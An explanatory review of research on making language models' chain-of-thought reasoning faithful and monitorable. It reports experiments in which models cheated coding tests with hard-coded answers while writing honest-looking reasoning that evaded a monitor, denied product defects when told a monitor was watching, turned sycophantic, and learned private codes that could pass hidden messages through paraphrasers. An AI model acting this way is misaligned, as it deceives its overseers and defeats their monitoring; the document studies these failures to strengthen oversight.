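A model could also earn the reward with a private code. If it wrote "general solution" before every cheating program and "cheat" before every honest one, its text would predict its programs perfectly but mislead every reader. To discourage this, the method limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain can move from those of the original model. It measures the change with a chi-squared divergence, where *q* is the original probability of each output and *p* the new one:

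χ² = Σ *p*²/*q* − 1

Suppose the original model cheats 10% of the time after writing "general solution". If training raises that to 20%, the divergence is 0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11. If training raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.78, well above the limits of 0.4 to 1 used in the main experiments. The limit therefore restricts new private meanings, but it doesn't remove any that the original model already had. It also leaves the model free to write different chains of thought than it did before.

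### What the information reward recovered

Bakker and Anwar first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which removed some of the steps a reader needed. A language model rated each chain out of 4 for how completely and clearly it presented the reasoning behind the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The information reward then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. For the worst of four chains per question, it recovered 60.8% of the loss. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions and 23.6% on competition maths.

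Rewarding length alone was competitive in this experiment, so much of the recovery may have come from writing more. Rewarding length did far worse when the damage was hidden cheating.

In that experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote short programs. The researchers showed it two tests for each program and held back a third. They rewarded it for passing the visible tests and for getting past a monitor that read its chain of thought. It learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed the third, along with reasoning that looked honest. The researchers then applied the information reward, without any reward for passing tests or satisfying a monitor.

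| Model | Average chain length (tokens) | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No focus on the worst chains | 182 | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed meanings | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

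The full method and the length reward produced chains of almost the same length, but the monitor detected nearly ten times the share of cheating with the full method. It detected an even larger share without the cap or the limit, but those versions caused several times as many false alarms and produced fewer correct programs. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

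In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B acted as a customer-support agent. It had learned from invented documents to deny product defects, and had also been given text saying that a monitor was watching for such reasoning. The information reward reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect. The monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%, although the chains of thought did not get longer.

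### Revelation and replacement

In both the programming and customer-support experiments, the model misbehaved less after training and became easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar distinguish two ways text can become more informative. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its text now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model switches to new reasoning and new behaviour that match each other.

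Both revelation and replacement occurred on a problem that asked for a function to convert degrees to radians. The visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. Before the repair, the model wrote out the correct formula, then submitted a program that returned stored answers for 90 and 60. After one training run, the model submitted much the same program but stated in its reasoning that it would handle only those two cases, and the monitor flagged it (revelation). After another run, the model wrote a program that worked for every angle (replacement).

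At the rates in the table, the original model would cheat in about 863 of every 1,000 programs, and the monitor would miss about 851 of them. After replacement, the model would cheat in about 266, and the monitor would miss about 167 of them. Even if the detection rate had stayed at 1.4%, the monitor would have missed only about 262, because the model cheated less.

Bakker and Anwar tested why the programs had improved by giving one model's chains to the other. The original cheating model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time from the repaired model's chains, compared with 12.0% from its own. The repaired model did only slightly better with the same chains, at 48.2%. Training had therefore mostly changed which chains the model wrote, not how it turned them into code.

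The repaired model also revealed more of its cheating. On problems where both models cheated, the monitor detected 37.8% of the repaired model's cheating and less than 2% of the original's. When the researchers counted only programs with stored answers for the visible tests, it detected 42.4% and 1.4%. The difference therefore doesn't seem to arise only because the repaired model cheated on different problems or in more obvious ways.

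*Position* describes the same choice in more general terms. It defines a consistency function that is 0 when a model's behaviour matches its description of that behaviour and −1 otherwise. A model that describes a general method and then returns stored answers scores −1. It can reach 0 by changing its description ("self-description") or its behaviour ("self-alignment"), and the score alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

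Replacement may be the better result for a company that wants a model to stop cheating. It is less useful to an investigator who wants to know why a deployed model made a particular decision, because the retrained model may no longer make decisions that way.

Replacement does not always improve behaviour either. *Position* cites Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It also warns that a model could pass a consistency test by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so it recommends combining such training with rewards for being helpful.

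Hase and Potts found a similar risk in their own method. A chain can correct the simulator only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which is mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. Giving those chains extra weight therefore also rewards the model for following cues. At a weight of 5, the larger models followed cues about as often as before, but Hase and Potts warn that a higher weight can make them follow cues more often.

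Some of their small gains on general questions also came from changes in the answers. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, the simulator improved just as much when it could not see the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its text becoming more informative. The advantage from reading the text did grow on logic problems, from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on questions about justice, from 1.5 to 3 points.

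### Predicting an answer without explaining it

Even when the behaviour stays the same, text can predict it without describing its cause. Most simply, the text can state the answer early. If a model writes "the answer is C" and then answers C, the text fully predicts the output but doesn't explain why the model chose it. Anwar and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation, or an excerpt from the output, also meets their condition for information.

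Bakker and Anwar found copied answers in 34.7% of the programming chains after training. These copies accounted for little of the improvement. When the researchers deleted them, the monitor detected 35.6% of the cheating, compared with 37.4% when they were left in. Among chains that had never contained a copy, it detected 27.3%, compared with the original 1.4%.

Bakker and Anwar also tested how much the reward depends on having any reasoning. On 50 science questions, they replaced the trained model's chains with the final answer alone. The average reward was 0.103 nats per token for the bare answer and 0.100 for the original reasoning. Since the reward does little to encourage reasoning, they think that models keep writing real reasoning because their earlier training inclines them to.

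The cue-based methods are somewhat stronger on this point. After training, the model in the donut example wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but added: "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Removing the user's opinion changes the answer, so the text correctly identifies something in the prompt that affected it. It is less clear that the model first arrived at "yes" and then decided to defer, as the text describes, because the simulator would have made the same correct prediction if the opinion had influenced the model from the start.

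To test whether the reasoning text affected the output, Bakker and Anwar cut chains short at evenly spaced points and made the model answer. They then measured how much the probability of a particular outcome, such as a cheating program, differed from its probability after the full chain. With training, the average difference rose from 0.022 to 0.135 nats in the programming experiment and from 0.034 to 0.094 nats in customer support, out of a maximum of about 0.69, so the text had more influence on the output. Another language model judged that the program matched the reasoning in 78.6% of cases, up from 6.8% before training.

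The result was different when they trained a DeepSeek model on three sets of requests for harmful help. A monitor that read part of each chain predicted more accurately whether the final answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about 5 points on the other two. The chains were shorter than before training, so added length cannot explain the gain. But cutting the chains short affected the answers' safety no more than it had before training.

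On these requests, the model seems to have become more consistent without relying more on what it wrote. In the set with the largest gain, 68.8% of the partial chains that preceded a safe answer contained a plan to comply with the harmful request before training, compared with 23.6% after. The monitor had fewer misleading plans to read, but the model may still have decided to refuse mainly on the basis of the request itself.

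## Training the answer to depend on the text

A model's text can predict its answer even if the model doesn't use the text to produce that answer. Several methods therefore train the model so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Some show the model damaged reasoning during training, and others restrict what it can learn from the question.

### An early attempt

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, began by measuring how much twelve models relied on each route from question to answer. One of their questions was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 wrote a variant that asked about Neptune, along with reasoning for both versions. Poseidon and Vulcan rule different elements, while Poseidon and Neptune both rule the sea, so the two pieces of reasoning support opposite answers. The researchers then mixed the questions and the reasoning and measured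 how far accuracy fell:

indirect effect = normal accuracy − accuracy with the original question and the variant's reasoning

direct effect = normal accuracy − accuracy with the variant's question and the original reasoning

Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time, but 50% of the time when given the wrong reasoning and 80% when given the wrong question. Its indirect effect is 40 points and its direct effect is 10, so it relies more on the reasoning text than on the question.

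The results varied widely between models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. The chat version of the same model had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7, which suggests that training on human feedback had made its answers depend less on the text. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning. Its indirect effect on GSM8K was 21 points, compared with 56 for the weaker ChatGPT, because GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. Like the deletion score, these measures can make a capable model look unfaithful because it repairs damaged reasoning.

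Paul and colleagues then built FRODO, which uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, after training on pairs of good and bad chains. The other reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. The training of the answering model has three parts:

- After correct reasoning, it learns to give the correct answer.
- After altered reasoning, it learns to give the answer that the altered reasoning supports. If the text says that Vulcan rules the sea, the model should answer that he is similar to Poseidon.
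- It learns to score the correct answer higher after correct reasoning than after altered reasoning, by at least a fixed margin.

On StrategyQA, a version with 3 billion parameters had an indirect effect of 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training on reasoning. Without the second part of the training, which teaches the model to follow altered reasoning, the indirect effect was 34.6, so that part accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy also rose from 65.1% to 82.1%. On QuaRel, another set of reasoning questions, the indirect effect rose by only 2 points.

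The answering model still sees the question, so it can still answer directly from the question without using the reasoning text. Training only gives the model practice on cases where doing so produces the wrong answer.

### Training on damaged reasoning

Counterfactual sensitivity regularisation, a method from September 2025, applies a similar idea to a single model but changes much less of the text. It alters one operator in a reasoning step, such as a plus sign, and penalises the model if its answer stays the same.

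In the roofers problem, Rob needs 120 minutes and Royce needs 40 minutes more than double that. Suppose the model writes that Royce needs 2 × 120 + 40 minutes and gives the answer 280 a probability of 0.95. The method changes the line to 2 × 120 − 40, which equals 200. If the line were code, Python would now return 200 every time. A language model can still read "40 minutes more" in the question, so it may answer 280 anyway. The training loss discourages this:

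loss = ordinary loss − λ × D(answers after the original text ‖ answers after the altered text)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the only possible answers are 280 and 200. If the model still gives 280 a probability of 0.90 after the change, D is about 0.02 and the loss falls by less than 0.01. If it now gives 200 a probability of 0.90, D is about 1.99 and the loss falls by about 1. Training therefore favours answers that follow the altered line.

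However, the loss rewards any change of answer, so a model that noticed the wrong sign and answered 317 could score as well as one that worked out 200. The loss also discourages the model from noticing and correcting a mistake, which most users would want it to do.

The method depends on operators with a clear meaning. Changing a plus to a minus has a definite effect on the result, and a program can check that the altered step is wrong. It is much harder to find the operator in "the term is fair because both sides can cancel", or to say what should follow from changing it. The reported gains were much smaller when models answered open questions from retrieved documents. The method therefore works best on tasks that are partly symbolic, and for many of those a developer could instead have the model write code and run it.

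In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) replace whole steps, so they don't need operators. They collected 250,000 facts from the database Wikidata and 100,000 simple sums. To test a step, they replace it with a loosely related fact in the same style and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, they count the step as causally important. Otherwise, they delete the step and everything after it, and the model rewrites the rest until every step matters and the answer is the same as before.

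The resulting chain is the faithful half of a training pair. The unfaithful half is the original chain with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the faithful chain more likely relative to the unfaithful one.

The gains in faithfulness were small. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the share of causally important steps rose from 63.2% to 66.6%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 42.6%. This was the only one of six comparisons in which the gain in faithfulness was clearly larger than the statistical error. For Qwen3-8B on the same problems, the share rose from 32.9% to 33.6%, with an error of several points. The training pairs may partly explain the small gains, because one chain in each pair contains an out-of-place fact, and a model could learn to prefer the other just because it stays on topic.

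The pairs also go out of date. Whether a step affects the answer depends on the model, so updating the model can make a faithful example unfaithful even if its text stays the same. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift. They made new pairs before each of their three rounds of training, which added more computation to a method that already required a lot.

A later version of the method, LIFT, measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a step is replaced. A score of 3 means the answer becomes about 20 times less likely. LIFT also trains the model on correct answers, and the researchers varied the weight given to this training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

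| Weight on correct answers | Dependence, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Dependence, StrategyQA | Accuracy, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 39.2% | 1.02 | 60.0% |
| Half | 1.81 | 81.7% | 0.45 | 90.0% |
| Full | 1.33 | 86.7% | 0.45 | 90.8% |

Accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than half when the answer depended most on the text. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost less accuracy, scoring 76.7% with no weight on correct answers and 90.0% with full weight.

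LIFT also raised scores on two tests it did not train on directly. One cuts the chain short, and the other replaces a step but keeps the rest. Both tests also edit the text, so they are not fully independent checks.

### Restricting what the model learns from the question

Jia and colleagues leave the reasoning undamaged and change how reinforcement learning updates the model. They use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their four methods change only what the model learns from the responses and scores, whereas rewards for predictive text change the scores themselves. The four methods therefore need no simulator, judge or monitor during training.

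The **update mask** blocks attention from the answer to the question while the training software recalculates how likely each response was. The reasoning can still draw on the question. But the model wrote its responses with the question visible throughout, so the update trains it for different conditions from those in which it answers. The mask also doesn't work with the fast attention software that makes long texts practical. The extra computation and memory grow with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples them.

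The **gradient mask** avoids the mismatch. The answer can still attend to the question, and the network's calculations are unchanged, but the training signal cannot flow back through those attention links. Training therefore can't directly strengthen them, but the mask doesn't remove a shortcut the model already has. Its overhead is about the same as the update mask's.

The **CoT gradient** updates a network's weights using only the changes calculated at the reasoning positions. A network uses the same weights at every token position, and an ordinary update adds up the changes from all of them. Suppose that, for one weight, the question positions contribute a change of 0.5, the reasoning positions 0.2 and the answer positions 0.3. An ordinary update changes the weight by 1.0, while the CoT gradient changes it by 0.2. Errors in the answer still affect training, but only through the changes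 calculated at the reasoning positions. The method doesn't block attention or change the network's output. It works with fast attention, and the extra computation grows linearly with the length of the text.

The fourth method, **FACT**, makes the question less reliable instead of hiding it. It shifts each number in the network's representation of the question by a small fixed amount, for example from 0.30 to 0.35, in whichever direction makes the training loss worse. The model then learns from its responses with this distorted question in place. It can still attend to the question, but its reasoning also has to work from the distorted version. The method needs an extra pass through the layers above the distortion, which in these experiments meant the whole network because the distortion was at the bottom.

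### Results on arithmetic, code and maths

In the arithmetic experiment, the prompts for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model included a guess at the answer, attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. With all four methods, the model mentioned the guess much more often. Accuracy still levelled off at about 75% with most of the methods, which suggests that those models still relied on the guess. The CoT gradient did substantially better than the other methods on questions where the guess was wrong.

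A chain counted as mentioning the cue if it contained the guessed number. This is weak evidence by itself, because a chain that solves the problem properly will also contain that number whenever the guess is right. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the number either in the question or in the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

score = (shift from changing the reasoning − shift from changing the question) / (sum of the two shifts)

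If changing the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.6 nats and changing the question shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. Under ordinary training, the score became more and more negative, which means the answer came to depend mainly on the question. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT helped less consistently.

In the second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. With every method, the models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. Many of the programs looked up the visible inputs and returned the expected outputs, even though the sample prompt that Jia and colleagues print forbids this.

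None of the methods stopped the cheating, but three made it visible. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table. The table appeared much more often with the update mask, FACT and the CoT gradient, most reliably with the CoT gradient. A language model's judgments of the reasoning showed the same pattern.

In one of the published examples, the model's reasoning starts with some general remarks about invalid input. The model then announces a corrected version and writes out the lookup table that it goes on to submit. The cheating is visible, and the answer depends on the text, because the text contains a draft of the answer. A monitor can catch the cheating from this draft, but the draft doesn't explain why the model chose to cheat, and the remarks before it are still misleading.

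The third experiment tested whether the effect would carry over to cues the model had never seen. Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary maths problems and tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong cues added. They tried only the CoT gradient, because the two masks required too much computation for responses of up to 10,000 tokens. Throughout training, the CoT-gradient model was as accurate on problems without cues as a model trained the ordinary way. The two models followed wrong cues about equally often. But the ordinary model mentioned the cues less as training went on, while by the end about 90% of the CoT-gradient model's chains that followed a cue mentioned it.

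This is the best evidence that such training can make reasoning more revealing without reducing accuracy. The gradient measures also improved, but they are less convincing here because the methods work by changing what the gradients can do. The models were also small, and the cues were simple numbers that are easy to repeat.

All four methods act only during training, so the model can attend directly to the question again when it answers in use. *CASE* (2026) describes a method that also masks this direct path when the model answers. Across four sets of questions and three models, it improved faithfulness by more than 37% on average over the strongest alternatives, with competitive accuracy. The words of the reasoning are still not the only route from the question to the answer, because the activations at their positions can also carry information about the question.

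### Preference pairs or reinforcement learning

FRODO and FRIT train on preference pairs, while Jia and colleagues use reinforcement learning. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The study used about 1,200 GSM8K problems for each and tested the models on 200 others.

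| Parameters | Accuracy with DPO | Accuracy with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

The collapse at 3 billion parameters probably came from using the same training settings for every size. At 14 billion, accuracy differed by three questions, but the gap on the two faithfulness measures was larger. When a language model rated the reasoning, GRPO scored 0.748 out of 1 and DPO scored 0.576. On a test of whether the reasoning implied a reference explanation, GRPO scored 0.491 and DPO scored 0.314.

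Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the more promising way to make reasoning faithful. But in one of their tests a rater judged whether the reasoning was coherent and correct, and the other compared it with somebody else's explanation. Neither checked whether the model's answer depended on what it wrote. A model could do well on both by writing a good rationalisation, so the results mostly concern plausibility and correctness.

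GRPO rewarded the right format, the right answer and consistent numbers, while the preference pairs contained better and worse solutions. Neither signal directly rewarded the model for using its text to reach the answer. FRIT's pairs and the CoT gradient were both designed to encourage this. The design of the training signal probably matters more than the choice between GRPO and DPO.

### Will the dependence last?

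The main objection to all this work is that it tries to preserve a causal dependence between text and answer that better models will not need. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this dependence "useful, but unsustainable". As models do more reasoning in a single forward pass, their explanations will affect their answers less often. Mayne and colleagues therefore want explanations that describe the reasoning accurately, whether or not the text helped to produce the answer. A model that adds up a number's digits internally and then writes that it did so has given a true account, even if deleting the text would not change its answer.

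Mayne and colleagues' own experiments give this view some support. They randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, so some of the explanations that helped predict the models' behaviour probably had no causal role.

Training a model to depend on its written reasoning can also produce dependence that looks artificial. Swaroop and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, which is energetic dance music, at a funeral. The model wrote four sensible steps and answered yes, and replacing any one of them had no effect on its confidence. After training with LIFT, it wrote three similar steps and gave the same answer, but replacing any of them made that answer about 20 times less likely. The answer depends more on the text only because the model has become easier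 to mislead about something it already knew.

The objection is weaker for problems that a model cannot solve in one pass, because the answer already has to depend on the text. Training only has to stop the model from learning shortcuts around it. The maths experiment with the CoT gradient is consistent with this, since the model kept its accuracy. LIFT lost much accuracy when training gave no weight to correct answers, and regained most of it when training gave them weight.

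Dependence also gives readers a practical way to check the text. If the text has no effect on the answer, a reader can check it only against the model's behaviour or its internal computation. Behaviour can fit a false account, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by carrying the one, and researchers can interpret only parts of the computation. If the answer depends on the text, a reader can at least delete a bad step and see whether the answer changes. A bank that has to justify its loan decisions might accept a somewhat less accurate model in exchange for this check.

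No one knows how much accuracy leading models would lose if they were trained to make their answers depend on the text. The largest model that Jia and colleagues trained had 12 billion parameters and could do far less in a single pass than GPT-6 Astra. The answers of a model like Astra naturally depend on the text for fewer tasks, and developers would have to force that dependence on the rest.

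## Splitting the work between models and translating internal states

Training a model to depend on its written reasoning does not remove the direct path from question to answer, because one network still receives the question, writes the reasoning and gives the answer. Developers can instead divide these jobs so that some parts of the system never receive the question, or never receive the reasoning in its original words. If a model reasons entirely outside the text, another model might translate its internal states into text.

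### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies factored decomposition, which limits the information a model can use at each step. Suppose a user asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore and adds that they think the answer is no. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can use that opinion at every step. In factored decomposition, the model first splits the question into "When was the band The Shins formed?" and the same question about Paramore. It then answers each in a separate context that leaves out the original question. If a later sub-question needs an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into it. Finally, the model rereads the original question with the sub-questions and their answers (1996 and 2004), and answers yes.

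The user's opinion can't affect the two dates unless the model writes it into a sub-question. The opinion can still affect which sub-questions the model writes and how it uses the answers at the end.

The researchers tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They also tried a version in which the model wrote its sub-questions and answers in a single context.

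| | Ordinary chain | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of the single-context version more than that of an ordinary chain of thought, so the protection against them came from separating the contexts, not from the question-and-answer format.

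With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Separate contexts therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from an ordinary chain. One probable reason is that some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without getting an answer. In other cases, the sub-answers supported more than one option, and the model chose between them without discussing the conflict. Current models might lose less accuracy, but what each context contains would still be limited in the same way.

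### A reasoner, a paraphraser and an answerer

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski proposed dividing the work between three networks. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes the design, which a bank could use to assess a loan application as follows:

1. **The reasoner** reads the application. It writes that the income is adequate, but that many people in the applicant's neighbourhood have defaulted, so the bank should refuse.
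2. **The paraphraser** rewrites this reasoning in several ways that keep its meaning. Its weights are frozen, so training never changes them.
3. **The answerer** reads the application and one of the paraphrases, then writes the bank's letter. Training updates the reasoner and the answerer according to how good the letter is.

If the bank penalises letters that mention neighbourhoods, the answerer can learn to leave them out without changing the reasoner's weights. The habit of omitting them therefore can't carry over to the reasoning, as it could in a single network.

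The paraphraser is meant to disrupt private codes. A reasoner might learn to begin with "However" to prompt a refusal and "But" to prompt an approval, regardless of the rest of the text. Rewording would usually destroy that signal, and a frozen paraphraser can't learn to preserve it.

Separating the networks reduces the training pressure to leave things out of the reasoning, but doesn't remove it. The reasoner's training still depends on the letter, so the penalty can still favour reasoning that omits the neighbourhood. The bank could reduce this pressure further by scoring the reasoner only on whether the decision was right. Separation also doesn't make the answer depend on the reasoning, because the answerer sees the application and could base its decision on that alone, like the answering model in FRODO.

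Schulz credits Marks and colleagues with partially demonstrating the design in 2025. Training several networks together takes more computation, and frozen parts can limit what the whole system learns to do.

### What happens when reasoning is paraphrased

Paraphrasing has been tested more than the full design. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) used it to look for reasoning hidden in the form of the text, such as a choice between bullets and numbers that the model reads later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct maths chains from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.

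The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser rewrote the chains in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent. Models trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. Most of the text's benefit on these problems therefore seems to come from its meaning.

The hidden information might still matter more than a small drop in accuracy suggests. If paraphrasing lowered accuracy by one point but destroyed only a fifth of that information, destroying all of it could lower accuracy by about five points. The paraphrases also changed meaning as well as style. In one example, the model correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and wrote "Actually, hang on" before checking. The paraphrase changed this to "This is wrong", even though the result was right.

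A reader of the post suggested that a stronger test would be to paraphrase each chunk while the original model is still reasoning, so that it never continues from its own wording. Roger tried an exploratory version, but asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing. A drop under paraphrasing would therefore not have shown that the model was using a code.

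Using a paraphraser throughout training has a different risk, because the model can learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models, when trained hard enough, learned to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser. He suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only afterwards, or training with one and then switching to a very different one. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model probably doesn't rely on a code that the new paraphraser would destroy.

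A paraphrase test says nothing about completeness, however. Reasoning that leaves out the applicant's neighbourhood will still leave it out after a perfect paraphrase.

### Handing a half-finished plan to a frozen model

In *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness* (Biddulph, 2024), Caleb Biddulph agrees that reading chains of thought is a neglected way to understand models, but warns that current methods leave a significant risk of being misled. His proposals include penalising steps that don't follow from earlier ones, splitting tasks between model instances, and making a model define an algorithm before it fills in the inputs.

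Schulz explains that splitting a task also makes codes harder to use. Each instance receives only part of the text, so a hidden message has to be in the part that the right instance will read.

Another of Biddulph's proposals uses two planners, one that learns during training and one that stays frozen. The learning planner starts a solution, and the software switches to the frozen planner at a random point, say after the third step. The frozen planner writes the remaining steps and the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the third step more likely but leaves the first two alone.

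The first two steps might have helped only because the learning planner could use information in them that no other reader could. The third step had to help the frozen planner, which can't learn a new code. Since the handover can come after any step, every step eventually gets this kind of training. This may prevent the learning planner from developing shorter or better methods that the frozen one can't follow. Nobody had implemented the proposal when Schulz described it in October 2025.

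Schulz proposes a related restriction inside the network. As a transformer reads text, it stores numbers for each token position in a cache that attention at later positions reads. In his method, trusted KV caching, the model being trained still chooses every token, but it reads a cache produced by a copy of itself frozen before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the trained model has learned to use "apple" to mean "carry the one". Normally, its activations at that word could store this private meaning for later positions to use. If later positions instead read the frozen copy's cache, they get only the original model's representation of "apple". The trained model can therefore write text that produces useful activations in the original model, but it can't directly reuse new activations of its own.

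The two copies start out identical, so the change doesn't reduce accuracy at the start of training. They can also run side by side, which uses more computation but doesn't have to slow the system down. Schulz acknowledges that the trained model might still decode a private message within a single forward pass, and he presents no experiment. The cache also covers the question, so the direct path remains.

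### Reasoning written as an executable graph

A partial return to symbolic structure avoids some of these problems. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write their reasoning as a graph of small operations. For the roofers problem, some nodes would hold the numbers 2, 60 and 40, and others would say which earlier nodes to multiply or add. A program runs the graph and returns the value of the last node. This guarantees that the written steps determine the answer, as with Lyu and colleagues' programs, but it doesn't explain how the model turned the question into a graph.

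The models first learn to imitate reference graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewards a valid format, a correct result and, on arithmetic, intermediate values that match the reference. The table shows average accuracy for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On the last two tasks, the whole proof has to match the reference.

| Task | Imitating written reasoning | Reinforcement learning, free text | Reinforcement learning, graphs |
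|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with redefined operators | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| Generated arithmetic problems | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| Competition maths | 40% | 61% | 19% |
| Science proofs | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Proofs from stated rules | 48% | 10% | 61% |

Graphs could also be up to about six times shorter than free text. On four of the tasks, free-text reinforcement learning did worse than simply imitating written solutions, so it is a weak comparison there and the gain over imitation is more informative.

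On competition maths, graphs did far worse than free text. Senatorov and colleagues partly blame memorisation, since the models had probably seen many of these problems in training and free text makes it easier to reuse remembered solutions. The graph format may also be too narrow for many of the problems. The researchers say it may not suit open-ended or mainly linguistic reasoning.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether a neural network would follow the graph without being forced to. Each model wrote its own answer after the graph, then answered again after the researchers edited a node or an operation. A model passed if its answer matched the graph both before and after the edit. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 40.2% on competition maths, from 44.0% to 48.2% on generated arithmetic and from 49.4% to 52.4% on proofs from rules, but the models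 still failed about half the time or more. The training directly rewarded answers that matched the unedited graph, so the answers after an edit are better evidence of whether a model follows the graph.

Every graph-trained model scored zero on school maths problems in which the researchers had redefined the operators. For example, *a* + *b* could mean *a* + *b* − 2, making 240 + 40 equal 278. When a program ran Qwen3-4B's graphs with the new definitions, 44.3% gave the right result. Only 0.2% of the model's own answers were right, while 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems.

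Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised those answers. But the score of zero doesn't show that the model bypassed its graph, because running the same graphs with ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answers. The model may have followed its graph and ignored only the new definitions, which would explain why the two percentages are so close.

### Training models to describe their own computations

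These designs all try to keep the reasoning readable. Another approach is to accept that part of the reasoning stays inside the network and train a model to describe that part.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- **What does an internal feature represent?** If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
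- **What would happen if an activation changed?** For example, researchers process "Paris is the capital of" but replace one activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of".
- **Which parts of the prompt matter?** The model predicts whether its answer would change if someone removed the words "Hint: B".

Researchers can answer the last two questions by running the experiment, and existing interpretability tools supply reference answers for the first. These answers are a better training target than how convincing an explanation sounds. The last question turns a cue test into a training target, much like the simulation training of Hase and Potts.

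To ask a model about a feature, the researchers put the feature's vector into the model's input in place of a word's vector. The model described the feature, and a language model scored that description against the reference. After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on its own features, compared with 40% for an untrained copy and 59% for a method that reused the description of the most similar training feature. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same features, scored 70%, and even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored at most 74%.

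The differences were larger when the models had to describe whole activations, which they had not seen in training. The researchers used each description to predict where in a text the activation pattern would appear. The predictions correlated with the truth at 0.50 when Llama described its own activations, 0.34 for the larger Llama and 0.21 for Qwen.

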